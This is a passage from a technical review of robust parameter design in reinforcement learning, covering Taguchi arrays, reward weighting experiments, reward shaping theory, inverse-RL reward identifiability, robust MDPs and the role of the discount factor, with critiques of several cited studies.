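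Kaur and colleagues named two noise factors, the size of the object and its distance from the camera, but did not vary either systematically in their tests. Their confirmed design reached 96.3% accuracy, against 94.3% for the best runs in the array. They set aside a fifth of their 264 images for testing, so the improvement amounts to about one more nut classified correctly.

Kodathala used Taguchi's signal-to-noise ratio, but calculated it from a single number for each run. With one result, the larger-is-better ratio reduces to

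SN = −10 log₁₀(1/y²) = 20 log₁₀ y

This rises whenever y rises, so it ranks the runs exactly as y does and contains no information about variation. Having only twelve runs also made it hard to separate real effects from chance. None of the eight settings had a statistically significant effect at the usual 5% level.

Adding up the best level of each setting can mislead an analyst. For one of the five formulas, Kodathala's analysis predicted an average accuracy of 117%. The network trained with those settings averaged 89%, and one of the twelve array runs had already averaged 93%. For another formula, the analysis predicted an average loss of 0.17, but the network's loss was 0.71. Kodathala's final recommended settings reached 86.25% on validation frames, which were kept out of training, while the array run that had averaged 93% reached 89.03% on them.

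Some of the accuracies also look wrong. Half the validation frames showed fighting and half showed breaks, so a network that always gave the same answer should have scored 50%. Yet two of the twelve runs scored 0%, one scored 100%, and one of the five confirmation runs scored 0%. Kodathala had turned off frame shuffling in all four of these runs. If the accuracy check used only the first part of the unshuffled frames, those may all have come from one category, and a network that always gave the same answer would then score either 0% or 100%. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, one of the settings under test changed how accuracy was measured, which breaks the assumption that the settings don't affect the measurement.

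A proper crossed array would have needed no extra training here. The videos came from five camera angles, which Kodathala mixed together. Scoring each of the twelve networks separately on each angle would have given 60 results and shown which settings keep accuracy steady when the camera angle changes.

*Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine* (2026), a more recent and narrower example, uses an L25 array to choose the order in which to apply five scalers, which put data on a common scale. Here too, the array is meant to avoid trying every order.

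Some older work was closer to Taguchi's purpose. Bond, Peterson and colleagues, in *Using Taguchi's Method of Experimental Design to Control Errors in Layered Perceptrons*, wanted to limit both the size and the variance of a network's errors in the field. They listed noisy training data, too few samples and noisy inputs among the causes. *Optimizing the parameters of multilayered feedforward neural networks through Taguchi design* describes using signal-to-noise ratios to make a network for inspecting wood veneer less sensitive to noise, and Ortiz-Rodríguez (2013) also recommends robust design for neural networks. Data noise suits an outer array well because engineers can add it in known amounts. Unlike an agent's actions, however, these networks' outputs do not affect what input comes next.

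### A designed experiment on reward weights

Alfares and Khoogar's trial is the closest to the question of how to choose a reward. Their reward was a weighted sum:

r = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + a₃r₃ + a₄r₄ + a₅r₅

The terms r₁ and r₂ reward the robot for being near the goal and for approaching it, with a bonus of 100 for arriving. r₃ penalises being near obstacles, r₄ rewards moving away from them and penalises moving closer, and r₅ is a constant penalty for every step. Alfares and Khoogar gave each term's weight a low and a high value and trained an agent with each of the 32 combinations. Each run took 12 to 30 hours, so all 32 would take 16 to 40 days on one computer.

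They then ran every agent, unchanged, in a simulated room whose obstacles differed from those in training. They had each agent make 1,000 trips and repeated this three times. The response was the share of successful trips, which is separate from the reward, as it should be. The success rates below are averages of their published results over the 16 agents at each level.

| Weight | Low and high values | Success at low value | Success at high value |
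|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, being near the goal | 0.01, 0.5 | 61% | 61% |
| a₂, approaching the goal | 1, 20 | 61% | 62% |
| a₃, being near obstacles | 0.01, 0.5 | 55% | 67% |
| a₄, changing distance from obstacles | 1, 2 | 70% | 53% |
| a₅, time taken | 0.1, 2 | 43% | 80% |

The effects are almost perfectly additive. For example, raising a₄ loses about 16 points when a₅ is low and about 17 when a₅ is high. So in this room, a small array would have worked nearly as well as the full set of 32 for finding the best weights.

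The article's text contradicts these results. Alfares and Khoogar write that a₅ has a negligible effect and a₁ a remarkable one. They recommend a low a₃ and a high a₄, which are the worse levels in the table. The eight agents with that pair of levels succeeded on about 29% of trips when a₅ was low and 66% when it was high. Yet Alfares and Khoogar report 98.2% for their chosen reward, with a₅ in between. They may have mixed up the labels, since in both versions the most influential weight increases success, the next reduces it and the third increases it. A reader cannot tell which version is right, so the experiment is more useful as an example of the procedure than as advice on weights.

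The experiment used only one test room, so it also could not reveal a control-by-noise interaction. Alfares and Khoogar then tested the chosen agent in eight simulated mazes and on a small wheeled robot in a real arena, and it reached the goal each time. These trials tested transfer without retraining, but only for one reward, and another might have done as well or better in the same mazes. Running all 32 agents through the eight mazes would have shown whether any did, with 256 tests and no further training.

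### Choosing each run from earlier results

An array fixes every run in advance, whereas robust Bayesian optimisation chooses each new run after fitting a statistical model to the earlier ones. Bayesian optimisation can therefore devote most of its runs to promising settings, which matters when a run takes 30 hours.

In *Targeted Variance Reduction*, the designer starts with a simulator that returns a result f(x, z) for control settings x and noise conditions z, and with a probability distribution for z. The aim is to find the x with the highest average result over that distribution:

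g(x) = E[f(x, Z)]

No single run reveals g(x), because each run has only one noise condition. The procedure goes as follows.

1. Run the simulator at a few combinations spread across the control settings and across the likely noise conditions.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every combination of x and z, on the assumption that similar combinations give similar results. Because x and z are both inputs, the effect of z can differ from one x to another.
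3. Average the model over the distribution of z. This gives a prediction of g(x), with its own uncertainty, for each x. Call the x with the highest prediction x*.
4. Give every possible next run a score, and carry out the one with the highest:

   score(x, z) = P[g(x) > g(x*)] × {variance of g(x) now − variance of g(x) after a run at (x, z)}

5. Refit the model and repeat until the budget runs out. Then choose the x with the highest predicted average.

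The first part of the score favours settings x that may beat the current best, and the second favours noise conditions z from which the designer would learn most about those settings. Earlier two-stage methods chose x by one rule and then z by another. Scoring x and z together makes better use of their interaction.

The name is easy to misread because the variance in the score is the designer's uncertainty about an average, not the product's variation in use. The method doesn't try to reduce that variation.

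The paper gives an example with one control setting and one noise factor that interact strongly. After 10 initial runs and 25 chosen runs, the new method picked x = 0.053, while the best value was 0.051. A two-stage method settled on a lower peak near −1.6, and a method that ignored the noise factor also did poorly. In further tests, each repeated 100 times, the new method beat random runs, the two-stage method and two other methods. One of these tests had three control settings and three noise factors, with 30 initial runs and 60 chosen runs.

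The most realistic test used a simulated brake disc for a two-tonne car. The control factors were the disc's heat conductivity, density and specific heat. The noise factors were the car's speed, which averaged about 100 km/h, and its stopping time, which averaged 2.75 seconds. The aim was to minimise the disc's highest temperature, averaged over the variation in speed and stopping time. The new method found cooler discs than the other methods did, particularly when it had few runs.

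An average can hide the overheating a brake designer wants to prevent, because a disc that is cool in most stops but overheats in the hardest ones could have a better average than one that is always moderately warm. For the cake mix with the reversed interaction, this method would also choose the taller recipe if taller is better, even though its variance is much larger. A designer who wants consistent results can make f the quadratic loss from a target, since its average includes the variance. Other researchers have added a variance penalty directly when searching for rewards and training settings.

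None of these tests involved a learning system, but the method could transfer to one. It fits best when the designer wants to know how settings work with retraining, because each run then means training an agent with settings x in condition z, and choosing the pair well saves a whole training run. Without retraining, the saving is smaller, because testing a finished agent takes little compute and only a new x requires training. The model would also need to change, because it assumes that every simulation is exactly repeatable. Two agents trained with the same settings in the same condition can turn out differently, and if the model ignores this variation, a lucky training run may make a setting look better than it is.

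### Varying the conditions during training

Robust parameter design varies the conditions between tests of finished products, whereas domain randomisation varies them during training, usually at the start of each episode. Roboticists use domain randomisation so that a policy learned in simulation will work on a real machine. A designer could combine the two methods by training some agents on a narrow range of friction and others on a wide range, then comparing them on the same set of floors.

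Covering a wide range of conditions has a drawback if the designer cares more about some of them than others. Jang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, give the example of a heating and cooling system that should work best in normal weather but still cope with a heatwave. Methods that aim for good performance over a range of environments don't prioritize normal weather.

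Their alternative chooses the training weather deliberately. It estimates the agent's uncertainty by running one of its networks several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the outputs differ. It then adjusts the simulated temperature, humidity, wind and sunshine to increase that uncertainty, with a penalty for moving away from normal weather. The agent trains in the resulting weather and periodically in weather it has already seen. Jang and colleagues report a better combination of energy use and comfort than with earlier methods of choosing training environments. The size of the penalty is another control factor, which the designer uses to set how much rare weather counts.

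Randomisation also has a drawback when the agent cannot tell which condition it is in, because one policy then has to serve for all of them. An experiment by Nikulski and colleagues shows this with an agent that moves around a grid of three rows and four columns, where one exit gives a reward of +1 and another gives −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability p and otherwise slips sideways, and each step carries a small penalty. The best policy depends on both p and the step penalty. If slips are frequent, the best policy is to take a long route that avoids the bad exit, while a heavy step penalty makes it better to leave by the nearest exit, even the bad one.

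They trained a standard agent at p = 0.65 and p = 0.95, each with a light and a heavy step penalty. The agent had an input for the penalty but none for the slipperiness. Its estimates of future reward were most accurate slightly below p = 0.8, about halfway between the two training values, although it had never trained there. Over the whole range it chose the best action in 86.7% of positions, compared with 86.8% for an agent trained only at p = 0.8. The varied training improved the estimates on average but not the choice of actions.

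Their own method, robust successor features, gives the agent an input for each kind of variation. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights w, and that the dynamics are a weighted sum of known patterns, with weights p (now a list of numbers). The agent learns a matrix τ of expected future features for each state and action. The value of an action in a new task is then

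Q = pᵀτw

The same learned τ can therefore work with a new reward, new dynamics or both. Trained in the same four environments as the standard agent, this method chose the best action in 93.6% of positions. A version trained on varied dynamics but a single step penalty reached 91.3%, so in this grid varying the dynamics mattered more than varying the reward.

Nikulski and colleagues gave the agent the true weights in these tests, so the results show adaptation more than insensitivity. The Go1's operator could similarly see the stairs and change the gait. Robust parameter design is for cases where nobody will supply that information in use. The researchers also tested agents that had to estimate the weights from a few interactions, which is closer to what a shipped product could do.

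Nearly all the test conditions also fell within the range used in training. The researchers tried 620 combinations of slipperiness and step penalty, and only the 31 with the lightest penalty fell outside that range, by a small margin. Performance can collapse outside the trained range. Nikulski and colleagues cite agents that had mastered the video game Breakout but failed when the paddle was shifted by a few pixels. Margolis and Agrawal had a better result with a controller that was trained only on flat ground and then tested on platforms.

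Nikulski and colleagues also prove a limit on how far their agent can fall short of the best policy for a new task. The limit grows much faster with differences in dynamics than with differences in reward. Leaving aside the scale of the rewards and errors in learning, it multiplies the gap between the new reward weights and the nearest ones in the agent's set of reference tasks by up to 2/(1 − γ). It multiplies a gap in dynamics by up to about 2γ/(1 − γ)³, and this term is small only if every reference task resembles the new one, because any of them may determine the agent's next action. The multipliers are 20 and 1,800 with γ = 0.9, and 200 and nearly 2 million with γ = 0.99. These are worst cases, and the actual losses in the grid were far smaller, but the large multipliers make the guarantee for new dynamics very weak when the agent looks far ahead.

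## What theory says about rewards and discounts under changed conditions

Nikulski and colleagues assume that the reward still describes the task after the dynamics change. But some rewards that train a perfect agent in the original conditions no longer describe the task in the new ones. The best-understood examples are rewards with hints that designers added to speed up learning.

### Reward shaping

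A robot that earns a reward only when it reaches its destination may wander for a long time before it has anything to learn from, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress. This practice is known as reward shaping.

Added rewards can change which behaviour is best. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Knox) describes a grid where an agent should reach a goal in as few steps as possible. A reward of −1 for every step until the goal expresses this aim exactly. A reward of +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step encourages progress, but it also lets the agent earn more by stepping back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts a similar failure, in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle rode in circles.

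Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the true reward plus a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains by moving to a state with higher potential and pays the gain back if it returns. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

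[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. (If the run ends, the final state must have a potential of 0.) The total depends only on where the agent started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

This calculation does not involve the dynamics, so the bonus preserves the best policy whichever state follows from each action. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the theorem for any dynamics and any choice of starting states. Fu and colleagues summarise the converse, that no other kind of bonus is certain to preserve the best policy when the designer does not know the dynamics.

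The bonus does affect learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with the bonus makes the same updates as a learner that has no bonus but starts with the potentials included in its estimates of future reward. The potentials therefore speed up training if they are good and slow it down if they are bad. If training with bad potentials stops early, the agent may still behave as though they were accurate.

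The bonus must also use the same discount factor as the training. If the designer builds it with γ but trains the agent with a lower value γ′, the potentials no longer cancel. Besides −Φ(s₀), the agent collects

(γ − γ′)[Φ(s₁) + γ′Φ(s₂) + γ′²Φ(s₃) + …]

With γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.9, this adds 0.09 × 10 = 0.9 to the reward for every step spent in a state with potential 10, and staying there forever adds a discounted total of 9. A designer who tries several discount factors without rebuilding the bonus therefore also changes the task. This is an interaction between two control factors, the kind that designers assume is negligible when they use small arrays.

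### The same bonus attached to an action

The guarantee depends on calculating the bonus from the state the agent actually reaches. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent is in state s, where action a has a true reward of 0 and action b has a true reward of 1. In training, a leads to state X and b leads to state Y, and the episode ends one step later. X has a potential of 10, while s, Y and the final state have a potential of 0. The bonus is therefore 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 for choosing a and 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 for leaving X.

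Suppose the designer, or an algorithm that learns rewards from data, attaches the bonus to the action instead of the state it leads to. The rewards at s become 9 for a and 1 for b. (If an action had several possible outcomes, its reward would include the average bonus in training.) This makes no difference in training, where a still totals 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0 and b still totals 1.

Then the destinations swap, so that a leads to Y and b leads to X. Action a still gives a reward of 9, but the penalty for leaving X now follows b instead of a.

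| Reward | a in training | b in training | a after the swap | b after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bonus from the state reached | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bonus attached to the action | 0 | 1 | 9 | −8 |

With the bonus attached to the action, the agent wrongly picks action a. Retraining does not help, because a new agent trained on the same reward after the swap would also learn to pick action a.

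Knox gives a more everyday example, in which an agent on a grid gets a reward of 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. This produces the right behaviour on the original grid, but if someone moves the goal without rewriting the reward, the agent heads for the old location. A reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal still works after the move, because it depends on reaching the goal and doesn't prescribe a route.

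Fu and colleagues studied which learned rewards produce the right behaviour under all dynamics. They proved that, for tasks whose true reward depends only on the state, such a learned reward must also depend only on the state. Conversely, a state-only reward that produces the right behaviour under one set of dynamics does so under all of them, provided that the original dynamics connect the states closely enough.

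In tests on small random worlds with 16 states and four actions, a learned reward that depended only on the state matched the true reward and worked equally well under new dynamics. Without that restriction, agents trained on the learned reward did only slightly better than agents acting at random. On the ant with two damaged legs, new agents trained on a state-only reward scored 130.3, compared with −44.8 for the rival method and 315.5 for the true reward.

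The restriction does not suit every task. For example, the Go1's reward penalizes jerky commands, which a reward that depends only on the robot's position and speed cannot do.

### What behaviour under one set of dynamics leaves open

In the training world above, the faulty reward and the true one make b better than a by the same amount, so no one could tell them apart by watching an expert there. This is a general problem for inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward from demonstrations.

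In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward remains after unlimited demonstrations from an expert who makes mistakes at a known rate, with worse mistakes being rarer. Two kinds of change to the reward leave the expert's behaviour the same. One is potential shaping, and the other moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average reward the same.

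For instance, suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 101 for X and −99 for Y. If a new floor makes X happen 60% of the time, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages 0.6 × 101 − 0.4 × 99 = 21. Skalse and colleagues proved that the error has no limit, because for every state and action whose outcome probabilities change, a reward that fits the training behaviour perfectly can have any average value in the new conditions.

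That result applies to rewards that may depend on the next state. A designer who writes a shaping bonus by hand should make it depend on the next state, which makes it safe under any dynamics. But when an algorithm infers the whole reward, letting that reward depend on the next state makes it less certain to transfer.

Some newer algorithms learn estimates of future reward instead of a separate reward. A user can then work out the reward from these estimates. According to Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, the estimates mix the reward with the dynamics, which limits how well the reward transfers.

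A designer who adjusts a reward by hand until an agent behaves well in one simulator faces much the same problem. Two candidate rewards may lead to the same behaviour in that simulator but different behaviour elsewhere, and the designer cannot find out which is better by running the simulator more.

### Learning from several sets of dynamics

A single observation after the swap would settle the question in the worked case, since an expert with the true reward picks b and the faulty reward predicts a. The general argument is similar. If we set aside shifts between the outcomes of an action, every reward that fits an expert's behaviour under one set of dynamics differs from the true reward by

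γ × (average potential of the next state) − (potential of the current state)

for some choice of potentials. The average depends on the dynamics. To fit the behaviour under two sets of dynamics, the same difference must have this form under both, possibly with different potentials. If the dynamics are similar, many differences pass this test. If they are different enough, the only difference left is a constant added to every reward.

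Knox points out that adding a constant to the reward at each step is harmless only when all runs from a given state have the same length. For example, adding 2 to a reward of −1 per step gives +1 per step, so an agent that could end the run by reaching its goal earns more by never reaching it.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) illustrates the value of varied environments with a maze task that has three goals and some squares of lava. The expert always walks to the nearest goal, so demonstrations in one maze reveal only that goal, however many there are. After each demonstration, the algorithm picks the maze where behaviour based on its current reward estimate is expected to fall furthest short of the best possible. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and most of the lava.

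Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a guarantee for transfer with retraining, in which the learner trains a new agent for each condition on the estimated reward. The learner can request demonstrations under any dynamics on a fixed list. It goes through the list in turn until its reward estimate is reliable, then always chooses the dynamics that would reveal most about the parts of the reward it knows least well.

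They measure how much less true reward such an agent earns than the best possible agent for its condition. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that this shortfall in a condition P is at most

d/N + g(P)B²

N is the total number of demonstrations. The number d grows with the number of independent reward features that the listed dynamics can reveal. B limits the size of the reward's weights. g(P) measures how strongly the best behaviour in P depends on features that none of the listed dynamics reveal.

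For conditions on the list, g(P) is zero and the shortfall approaches zero as the learner collects more demonstrations. A longer list lengthens the initial phase but does not change the rate at which the shortfall shrinks. For a condition outside the list, g(P)B² may remain however many demonstrations the learner collects, and only a different list can reduce it.

Villin and colleagues tested this in random worlds with 20 states and five actions. Each learner had a list of ten available sets of dynamics and 100 demonstrations. In "uniformly diverse" lists, rewards transferred about equally badly between all pairs of dynamics. In "arbitrarily diverse" lists, some dynamics resembled each other and others differed from the rest. The table gives the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 sets of dynamics that were not on the list.

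| Method | Dynamics demonstrated | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | Several | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after the initial phase | Several | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Method of Kleine Buening and colleagues | Several | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each set of dynamics in turn | Several | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred from one set | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
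| GAIL, an adversarial imitation method | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Direct copying of the expert's policy | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME, a single policy imitating several experts | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |

The reward inferred from one set of dynamics did worse in 1,000 new conditions than a policy that copied the expert's actions under those same dynamics, even though a new agent was trained on the reward for each condition and the policy was used unchanged. So a reward does not necessarily transfer better than a policy.

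On the uniformly diverse lists, almost all of the improvement came from using several sets of dynamics. Using them in turn cut the shortfall from 18.18 to 3.15, and choosing them actively reduced it only slightly further. RIME came close to these results with one unchanged policy. On the arbitrarily diverse lists, using the dynamics in turn helped much less, because many demonstrations repeated information from others. Active choice mostly selected dynamics that resembled many others and the one that differed most from the rest.

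In a second experiment, the learner chose among 100 mazes. It did as well after 20 demonstrations as it did after 100 when it took the mazes in turn. The learner often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that no ordinary square was worth more than any other.

The evidence comes only from these small worlds, the largest of which had 49 states, and the learner could store a separate value for each state. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and, in its main form, that the expert acts optimally apart from a known degree of randomness. Villin and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. The theory also requires the initial phase that their best method skipped, so it does not fully explain their results.

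Their bound still makes precise the second assumption of robust parameter design, that the engineer knows the important noise factors and can set them in tests. More tests under the chosen conditions reduce chance error, but they do not help with a condition that differs from all of them in a way that matters. A designer may learn little more from nine floors with slightly different friction than from one, and would probably learn more from fewer floors that require different behaviour, such as ice, stairs and deep grass. The bound cannot be used to identify the missing floor, because calculating g(P) requires knowing P.

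When the new condition is known, a designer can use data from it directly. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study transfer between worlds that may differ in their dynamics, discount factor and how randomly the expert acts. They avoid ambiguity about the reward by assuming that the reward for one reference action is known in every state. They compare two methods, one that infers the reward first and then plans with it, and one that solves both problems together.

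Their test used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight treatment combinations, with no treatment as the reference action. With the fewest demonstrations, solving both problems together cut the mean squared error in estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss in actual performance fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. Most of the gain was in predicting how well patients would do. If the task metric is the quality of treatment, the simpler method was nearly as good.

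### Worst cases, means and variances

When several rewards fit the data and no more data is available, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing whatever does best under the least favourable of these rewards. In its example, Alice likes some objects on a road more than others, and the aim is to work out how much she prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. Six pieces of feedback leave every value from −0.62 to 1.02 possible.

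The algorithm picks the midpoint of the range, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. The usual approach of picking any reward that fits the data could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true answer was 0.39. Because the range includes negative numbers, the feedback did not establish which policy Alice preferred. Reporting the possible error of 0.82 may therefore be more useful than reporting the estimate itself.

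Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they have no probabilities for the different rewards. Similarly, a designer who knows which floors are possible but not how common they are can't calculate a mean or variance across them.

A robust Markov decision process applies worst-case reasoning to the dynamics. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor described earlier. The robust version replaces the single set of dynamics with a set U of possible ones, and the best policy is the one with the highest guaranteed return:

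maximise over π: the minimum over P in U of the expected discounted return of π under P

Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) showed how to solve this problem when the worst outcome in each state can be chosen independently of the others. The value of a state is then

V(s) = maxₐ {R(s, a) + γ min_p Σ p(s′)V(s′)}

where p ranges over the possible outcome probabilities for that state and action. This makes the calculation manageable but often too pessimistic. A real floor has roughly the same friction throughout, whereas the formula allows ice wherever the robot needs grip and rubber wherever it would be better to slide.

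Choosing a design by its worst case can lead to a different choice from using its mean and variance. Suppose a designer tests two settings for a walking robot in 100 equally common conditions and measures the percentage of each test for which the robot stays up.

| Setting | Results | Mean | Variance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 in 99 conditions, 0 in one | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| B | 75 in 50 conditions, 95 in 50 | 85 | 100 | 75 |

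A has the higher mean and the lower variance, so robust parameter design would select it, but B has the better worst case. A is the better choice if falling at once means only that someone has to pick the robot up, and B is better if it means that the robot falls onto a child. The fifth assumption, that mean and variance capture what matters, fails here as it did for the part that breaks if it is 10 units off. Taguchi's larger-is-better loss, k/y², would still rule out A, because a result of 0 makes the loss infinite.

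A compromise is to average over the worst few conditions, a measure known as conditional value at risk. Over the worst 5%, A averages 80 and B averages 75. Over the worst 2%, A averages 50 and B still averages 75. The ranking of A and B depends on the percentage, which the designer has to choose.

Worst-case methods still depend on testing the right conditions. A designer who draws nine of them at random has a 91% chance of missing the one where A fails. A would then score 100 every time and look perfect by every measure. The designer would need 299 random draws for a 95% chance of including that condition.

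The opposite problem occurs when one floor is so bad that every robot falls over immediately. Every setting then has a worst case of 0, so the worst-case criterion cannot distinguish between them. Measuring how far each result falls short of the best achievable on the same floor solves this, because every setting's shortfall on the bad floor is 0. Kleine Buening et al. and Villin et al. both measure performance this way.

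### The discount factor

The discount factor can define part of the task by setting how much a later success is worth, and it can also be a training setting that makes learning more stable. Knox recommends keeping these two uses separate. When someone judges a robot by how long it goes without falling, the discount factor is only a training setting, but it can still change which behaviour the robot learns.

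Knox shows this with two loops that start and end at the same state, either of which the agent can repeat forever. The first gives a reward of 1 and then 0, and the second gives 0 and then 2. The first loop is better when γ is below 0.5 because its reward comes sooner, and the second is better when γ is above 0.5 because its reward is larger.

A similar choice shows how the discount factor interacts with the conditions. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 5 now or 10 after d steps. It waits if 10γᵈ > 5, which means γᵈ > 0.5. At γ = 0.9, it waits only if d is at most 6, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. At γ = 0.99, it waits if d is at most 68.

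Suppose the larger reward is at the far end of a room, and a heavy load slows the robot so that it needs seven steps to get there instead of six. The rewards are the same, but an agent retrained with the load at γ = 0.9 would take the reward of 5. An agent trained without the load and used unchanged may still go for the reward of 10, which is the right choice if the designer cares about total reward. At γ = 0.99, going from six steps to seven would not change the retrained agent's choice, but going from 68 to 69 would.

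The effect of the discount factor γ also depends on how long each step lasts. Knox calculates that in driving software that acts every tenth of a second, a reward falls to a tenth of its weight after 2.2 seconds at γ = 0.9, 23 seconds at 0.99 and nearly four minutes at 0.999. The Go1 acts 50 times a second, so at γ = 0.99 the same fall takes about 4.6 seconds. Doubling the control rate without changing γ would shorten this to 2.3 seconds. To keep the original horizon, the designer would have to raise γ to the square root of 0.99, about 0.995.

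The starting state can also change how policies rank. Knox describes an argument by Naik and colleagues (2019) about tasks that never end. If the agent cannot represent the ideal policy, which of its available policies has the highest discounted return may depend on the starting state. Discounting gives the first steps most of the weight, even though the starting state may hardly matter over a long enough run.

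All this might suggest setting γ as high as the task requires. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, proved that a lower value can be better when the agent knows the dynamics only roughly. Their agent estimates the dynamics from n samples of every action in every state, then plans as if the estimates were exact. The designer judges the result with a discount factor γₑ, but the agent plans with a possibly lower γ. If rewards lie between 0 and Rₘₐₓ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

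Rₘₐₓ[1/(1 − γₑ) − 1/(1 − γ)] + [2Rₘₐₓ/(1 − γ)²] × e

where

e = √[(1/2n) log(2|S||A||Π|/δ)]

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be best for the given reward and γ under some dynamics. The part before the plus sign is the cost of looking less far ahead, which disappears when γ equals γₑ. The part after it is the cost of errors in the estimated dynamics, which grows rapidly with γ because a longer plan has more steps in which errors can build up.

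The next table uses γₑ = 0.99 and Rₘₐₓ = 1. It holds e fixed as γ varies, although |Π| grows with γ.

| Planning γ | Cost of looking less far ahead | Total if e = 0.01 | Total if e = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90 | 92 | 90.2 |
| 0.96 | 75 | 87.5 | 76.3 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 200 | 20 |

With the larger error, the bound is lowest near γ = 0.96. With an error a tenth as large, which takes about 100 times as much data, planning at the full 0.99 is best. The bound's values guarantee little, since no policy can lose more than 100 here. Its use is in showing that an agent with a less accurate model should plan less far ahead.

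Jiang and colleagues considered errors from limited data. A change in the dynamics after training also leaves the agent acting on wrong probabilities, and more data from the old conditions would not correct them. A lower discount factor may therefore help an agent transfer to new conditions without retraining, but their theorem does not prove this.

Later researchers connected discounting with regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its data. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) showed that for some algorithms, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty to the quantity that training minimises. In the paper's experiments, the benefit of a lower discount factor depended strongly on the amount and distribution of the data.

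Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a link to worst-case planning. A short calculation shows the idea. In a task that never ends, suppose that at every step there is a probability ε that an adversary moves the agent to the worst state of all, whose value is Vₘᵢₙ. The value of a state is then

V(s) = maxₐ {R(s, a) + γ(1 − ε) × (average value of the next state) + γεVₘᵢₙ}

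The last term is the same for every action, so it does not affect the choice. The agent behaves exactly as if there were no adversary and the discount factor were γ(1 − ε). Planning with a discount factor of 0.9 when the objective uses 0.99 is therefore equivalent to preparing for a 9% chance of disaster at every step.

Lowering the discount factor gives only crude protection, because real disasters are rarely equally likely everywhere. For example, a slippery floor is dangerous when a robot turns sharply but harmless when it stands still. A robust Markov decision process can represent this difference, while a lower discount factor gives less weight to future rewards in both cases.

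A lower discount factor can also make an agent look more robust than it is. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays up, and a new floor gives it a 1% chance of falling at each step. At γ = 0.9, its expected return drops from 10 to 9.2, a loss of 8%. At γ = 0.99, it drops from 100 to 50.3, a loss of 50%. The robot falls equally often in both cases. A designer who measured robustness by the drop in return would wrongly conclude that the lower discount factor helped, because the discount factor also changes how the return is calculated. Measuring how long the robot goes without falling avoids this problem.

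## Experiments on rewards when the learning setup changes

The theory of shaping and discounting mostly describes the best policy for a given reward. Training often doesn't reach that policy, and how close it gets depends on the algorithm, its settings and luck. Two rewards with the same best policy can therefore produce very different agents, and the reward that works better with one algorithm may work worse with another.

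### Thousands of rewards in one small world

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how often this happens in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each step. The task metric is the number of steps without hunger, so a good agent eats until it becomes thirsty, goes to drink, and then returns to the food.

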